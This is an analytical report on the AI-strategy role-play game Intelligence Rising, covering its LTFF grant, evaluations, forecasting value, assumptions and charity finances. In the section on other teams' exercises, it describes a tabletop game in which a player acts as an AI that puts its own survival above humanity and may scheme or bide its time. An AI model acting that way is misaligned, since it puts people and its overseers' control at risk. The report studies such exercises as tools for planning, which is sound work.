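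Some of their recommendations don't depend on the games being accurate forecasts. They urge governments to plan for surprises, to back agreements with technical means of verification and to work out early whether and how they might nationalise an AI company. A game can reveal a gap in a plan without showing how likely that gap is to matter. For example, the Singapore Agreement had no provisions on outside companies, and anyone drafting a real treaty could check for the same omission.

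### Other teams' exercises

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted other groups to run AI role-plays so that people could compare the lessons, and some have. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and its makers also run a role-play based on it. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one session, alongside people playing the US president, the president's chief of staff and others. The AI's values, set by dice at the start, put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, and Adler had to act on those values as the AI grew more capable from round to round.

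In Intelligence Rising, the safety roll comes when a team deploys RTAI, and the facilitator tells the players what follows. In the *AI 2027* exercise, the roll comes first and a person playing the AI then acts on the result, so the AI can scheme, bargain or wait for a better moment. That player takes over some of the storytelling from the facilitator but still has to guess what an AI would do. Adler noted that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans.

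By contrast, RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of two-hour exercises. Girven counts 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of one scenario, in which players advise the US president. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for government support.

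Players most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while those more concerned about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues found that players' positions depended in large part on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favored a more aggressive response.

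RAND's exercise can't show whether China would race, because its scenario assumes that it will. But the scenario leaves open whether coming first is worth the risk, and the players had to argue about that. Intelligence Rising largely settles the question by making the first team to deploy safe RTAI the winner. RAND's players didn't all want to race when they were free to doubt the value of coming first, so some of the racing in Intelligence Rising probably comes from its victory conditions.

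## What is known about the value of the game and of the grant

### Sempere's review of the fund's grants

The LTFF set no target for Avin's $40,000, so anyone judging the grant afterwards has to choose a standard. The main outside review of the April 2019 round is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere looked up the recipients from that round and the previous one, in November 2018, on Google and two discussion sites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Sempere consulted few other people and aimed for a quick evaluation that would capture most of the value of a thorough one.

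| Sempere's rating | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 rated grants therefore met or exceeded expectations, or 11 of 17 without the six that had left little trace online. Sempere left another five grants, worth $195,000, unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest. Sempere also mentions a success rate of 30 to 40%, although 11 of 23 is 48%. The review doesn't include an explanation for the difference, but the lower figure fits if the total includes the five unrated grants, which makes the successes 39% of the grants and 33% of the money.

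Sempere showed the individual ratings to some of the fund's managers but didn't publish them, because a bad or mistaken rating could hurt the person concerned. Avin's grant isn't one of the two published examples, so the public can't tell how Sempere rated it or whether it was among the five left out. "Very little information" seems the least likely rating, since a search in 2021 should have turned up the 2020 paper. Sempere also found that people with experience of what they proposed to do had done better, and Avin had been running role-plays for almost two years. Both points suggest a favourable rating, but that is only a guess.

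The published examples show that a grant could get a good rating on little evidence. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, had received $39,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected after average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but noted that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly. Sempere rated a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow as having gone as expected, based largely on its organiser's account. By this standard, Avin's grant could have earned a good rating for a published paper and a working game, without evidence that players had learned anything.

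Readers who commented on the review disagreed about what the success rate showed. Sempere had at first found it disappointing, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk, because if a few grants do most of the good, a fund should back long shots and expect many of them to fail. Sempere answered that failures are encouraging only when success is all-or-nothing, like winning a lottery, and that repeated failure is a bad sign when results can fall anywhere along a wide range. Another commenter set aside the six unclear cases and counted six grants that exceeded expectations, five that met them and six that fell below, which would suggest that the fund's managers had judged their applicants' prospects about right.

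None of this would establish how valuable Avin's grant was, even if its rating were public. A grant can exceed low expectations and still achieve little, and Sempere acknowledged that leaving out total value was a weakness of the review.

No later assessment of the grant, by the LTFF or another funder, appears to be public. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) announcement lists another grant, of $6,917, for Avin and Jess Whittlestone to help apply the lessons of COVID-19 to preventing global catastrophes. The managers evidently still thought well of Avin, but this money was for separate work.

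### Whether playing changes people's minds

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, which they hadn't expected. In their account, a concrete path from the present to a very different future made it easier for professionals to discuss ideas that might otherwise sound too speculative. Players became humbler about strategy after watching rivals wreck their plans. They also paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and those who arrived sure of how AI would develop came to see how uncertain it was.

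The three facilitators describe these as impressions from talking to players during games and immediately afterwards. Such impressions can't show whether a change in players lasted a month. The facilitators also say that experience often conveys the scale and speed of change better than abstract discussion. Testing that would require comparing players with similar people who had spent the same four hours in a seminar.

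Some apparent changes in players' perspectives may come from the game's rules. Players usually began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, then moved on to catastrophic risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this as a sign that the game broadens people's perspectives. But the technology tree introduces more dangerous systems in later turns, so players would have had to turn to those risks whatever they believed.

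Players also often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to take control of the world's direction. The facilitators thought this scepticism might reflect a realistic view of markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century. This uncertainty makes it hard to judge the game by whether it changes players' beliefs, because persuading a sceptical player is a success only if the player was wrong.

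The earliest feedback came from players of the free-form games. Avin and colleagues reported that most would play again and that many wanted to read more about the organisations or strategies they had encountered.

Better evidence may exist but remain unpublished. According to CSER, the team surveyed participants before and after play, observed games and collected facilitators' assessments, and would publish the resulting papers "shortly". As of June 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, had yet to formally publish what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019, according to its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). The report lists a paper in preparation on how the game affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour.

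In the October 2024 preprint of their 43-game study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues credited a forthcoming evaluation to Lara Mani and colleagues. In the journal version, from February 2025, they promised a study using surveys and interviews "in due course" but no longer named Mani. No such evaluation appears to have come out by December 2026, so there are no public figures for how many players changed their minds, in which direction or for how long. Academic papers often stall for ordinary reasons, so the delay doesn't imply that the results were bad.

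Mani had also helped design the online game, so a published evaluation would not be fully independent. The choice of questions would matter too, because one of the game's stated purposes is to make RTAI and its dangers feel more plausible, and its sped-up timeline serves the same end. A survey that found more worry about AI after a game would show that the game persuades people, but showing that it also prepares them to make better decisions would require testing their decisions.

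### Role-play as a way of forecasting

The main evidence that role-play has any predictive value comes from experiments by Green and Armstrong. Avin and colleagues report only that acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions with "much greater accuracy" than the method it was compared with. They don't say how many conflicts the researchers used or how often either method was right, so the paper gives no accuracy rate to apply to a game about AI.

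The task was also narrower, because the groups only had to match the decisions made in particular conflicts. A game of Intelligence Rising covers a decade or more and involves dozens of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. If role-play predicted each major decision correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would get five in a row right 33% of the time and ten in a row 11% of the time. Real errors would not be independent, but an early one could make every later decision irrelevant.

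The designers choose which technologies exist in the game, and dice and the facilitator determine when they arrive and whether they are safe, so much of what happens doesn't come from the interaction between players. Two people acting out a trade dispute may discover that neither side can risk giving way, but negotiation between players acting as a president and a chief executive cannot show whether an AI system can be made safe.

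Playing a role can also bias people's judgement. Avin and colleagues cite research by Babcock and others in which role-players read the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. This bias may help when the game simulates a conflict with two real sides, because the real parties are biased too. It helps less when players are guessing at the outlook of a Chinese official or the head of an AI laboratory, because many of them know little about such people.

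The designers mostly present the game as a way to explore plausible futures, so forecasting accuracy isn't the only fair test. Avin and colleagues defend even strange endings by citing the researcher DeWeerd, who observed in 1974 that readers reject predictions that differ from their own but accept the same events once they have happened. A game might get people to take an unlikely future seriously before it happens. Avin and colleagues add that a role-play may also yield nothing new or useful, and the game gives players no way to tell in advance which unlikely futures deserve attention.

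### The game's own assumptions

Of the game's assumptions, fast AI progress has held up best. The designers chose the fast pace partly to keep world politics recognisable throughout a game, but by 2024 it looked closer to reality than they had expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both experts and professional forecasters also underestimated how well AI systems would score on standard tests by 2024 and 2025.

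This success is weak evidence for role-play as a method, because the designers wrote the technology tree before anyone played. It was also partly luck, as they had not meant the speed as a forecast. They judged the match themselves and had not published a dated list of predictions for others to check. For example, they had expected AI products to become hugely popular but had not specifically foreseen ChatGPT.

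AI progress has not slowed since that comparison, and by late 2026 the objection that the game moves too fast was much weaker. The most important part of the timeline remains untested because it is still in the future. According to CSER, games often cover ten to fourteen years, run into the 2030s, and typically continue until RTAI appears.

The choice of companies has aged less well. The teams represented large firms, not start-ups, and the designers implicitly assumed that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would last. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found it difficult to model the rise of firms such as Mistral AI, which release models openly. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led the field, and two of the three had begun as start-ups.

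The original choice was still defensible. Training advanced AI takes so much computing power that OpenAI turned to Microsoft for support, and Anthropic to Amazon and Alphabet. One team can represent a start-up and its backer, as long as the two don't seriously disagree. The designers have since partly corrected the problem by letting players represent OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The omission probably made the older games look safer than they should have. Every additional developer is another party that might break an agreement. If it reaches RTAI at the same time as the others, it also adds another safety check, and failing that check could end the world.

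### The charity and its finances

The game had a steady audience by the early 2020s. The 43-game study lists four games from the last four months of 2020, nine from 2021, 15 from 2022, 11 from 2023 and four from the first seven months of 2024. The fall after 2022 may not reflect lower demand, because the list leaves out games run by newer facilitators and games with the policy tree. All seven games for university courses were paid, and courses booked games in January 2022, 2023 and 2024. CSER also mentions games for successive cohorts of doctoral students. Some of these were probably repeat bookings, a modest sign that teachers found the game useful.

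The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the project from CSER and its collaborators. OpenCharities, a website with data on registered charities, lists the charity's registration date as 7 November 2022 and Avin as one of three trustees. The charity later acquired the rights to the game from nine people who had helped create it, in a transfer that Gruetzemacher and colleagues date to 2024.

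The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay reports that in its first 17 months it ran more than 20 games and reached about 150 players through 11 clients. It estimated the number of players by multiplying its 19 recorded games by an assumed eight players each. It had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, which made the game less dependent on a few experienced people, one of its oldest limits.

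Clients paid for little of this, as the charity earned £8,745 from its activities, under 4% of its income, and received £222,940 in donations. Most of the donations, £149,988, were for a documentary film by Nice Light Limited. Another £50,000 came in March 2023 from an individual the trustees don't name. The donor may have been Ramana Kumar, whose support Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge without giving a date or an amount. Gift Aid, a British tax relief on donations, added about £13,000.

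The trustees also report that leftover LTFF money, granted before the charity existed, passed into its accounts. If this came from the 2019 grant, Avin still had some of that grant unspent more than three years later. The sum was probably small. If the accounts count both the leftover money and the Gift Aid as donations, subtracting the film money, the anonymous £50,000 gift and the £13,172 of Gift Aid from the £222,940 leaves about £9,800.

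The 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising*, whose wargame is credited to Marc Warner, may be linked to Avin's game. The charity wrote in 2024 that it was helping to fund a documentary based on its own aims and methods, and that it was helping to design and adjudicate three games for it with an AI consultancy. This is probably the same film, since the titles match. If so, Avin's exercise influenced the film's game, regardless of who designed the final version.

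Income has grown since. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* lists income of about £306,500 and spending of about £220,100 for the year to April 2025. Income for the previous, longer period was £231,700. Because these totals don't separate fees from donations, they show that the charity could raise money, but not that more people wanted to play.

### Press coverage and work in 2026

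Press coverage brought the game's findings to people who hadn't played it. In March 2025 Axios wrote that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition in AI. The games don't support so strong a claim, because the designers built competition into the rules. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration, and to present coordination on AI as a matter of national security. The article doesn't report that anyone in the administration had played it.

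By 2026 the charity was also promoting *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) advertised a session on 2 June in which speakers from the charity, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency would present the game and lead the audience through a live exercise. The listing is evidence that large institutions were willing to appear alongside the charity, but not that a game had changed any of their decisions.

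### New researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recorded a second aim for the 2019 grant, to improve the pipeline for new researchers. Nobody appears to have tracked whether the grant achieved this. The LTFF published no follow-up on the research assistant Avin was to hire, and the charity's first annual report gives the numbers of games, clients and players but does not cover what the players did next.

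The game reached people at the right stage. In 15 of the 43 games, more than half of the participants were training for work in AI development or governance. But they had already chosen the field, so a list of their later jobs would not show that the game had brought them into it.

Both of Avin's co-authors on the 2020 paper later took senior positions, Fox as research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI and Gruetzemacher as executive director of the Transformative Futures Institute. Neither credits the grant for his career in the papers about the game, and both were already working with Avin by the time the first structured version appeared. A more useful test would be to ask players, a year or two after the game, whether they had changed jobs or research topics and whether the game had contributed to the change.
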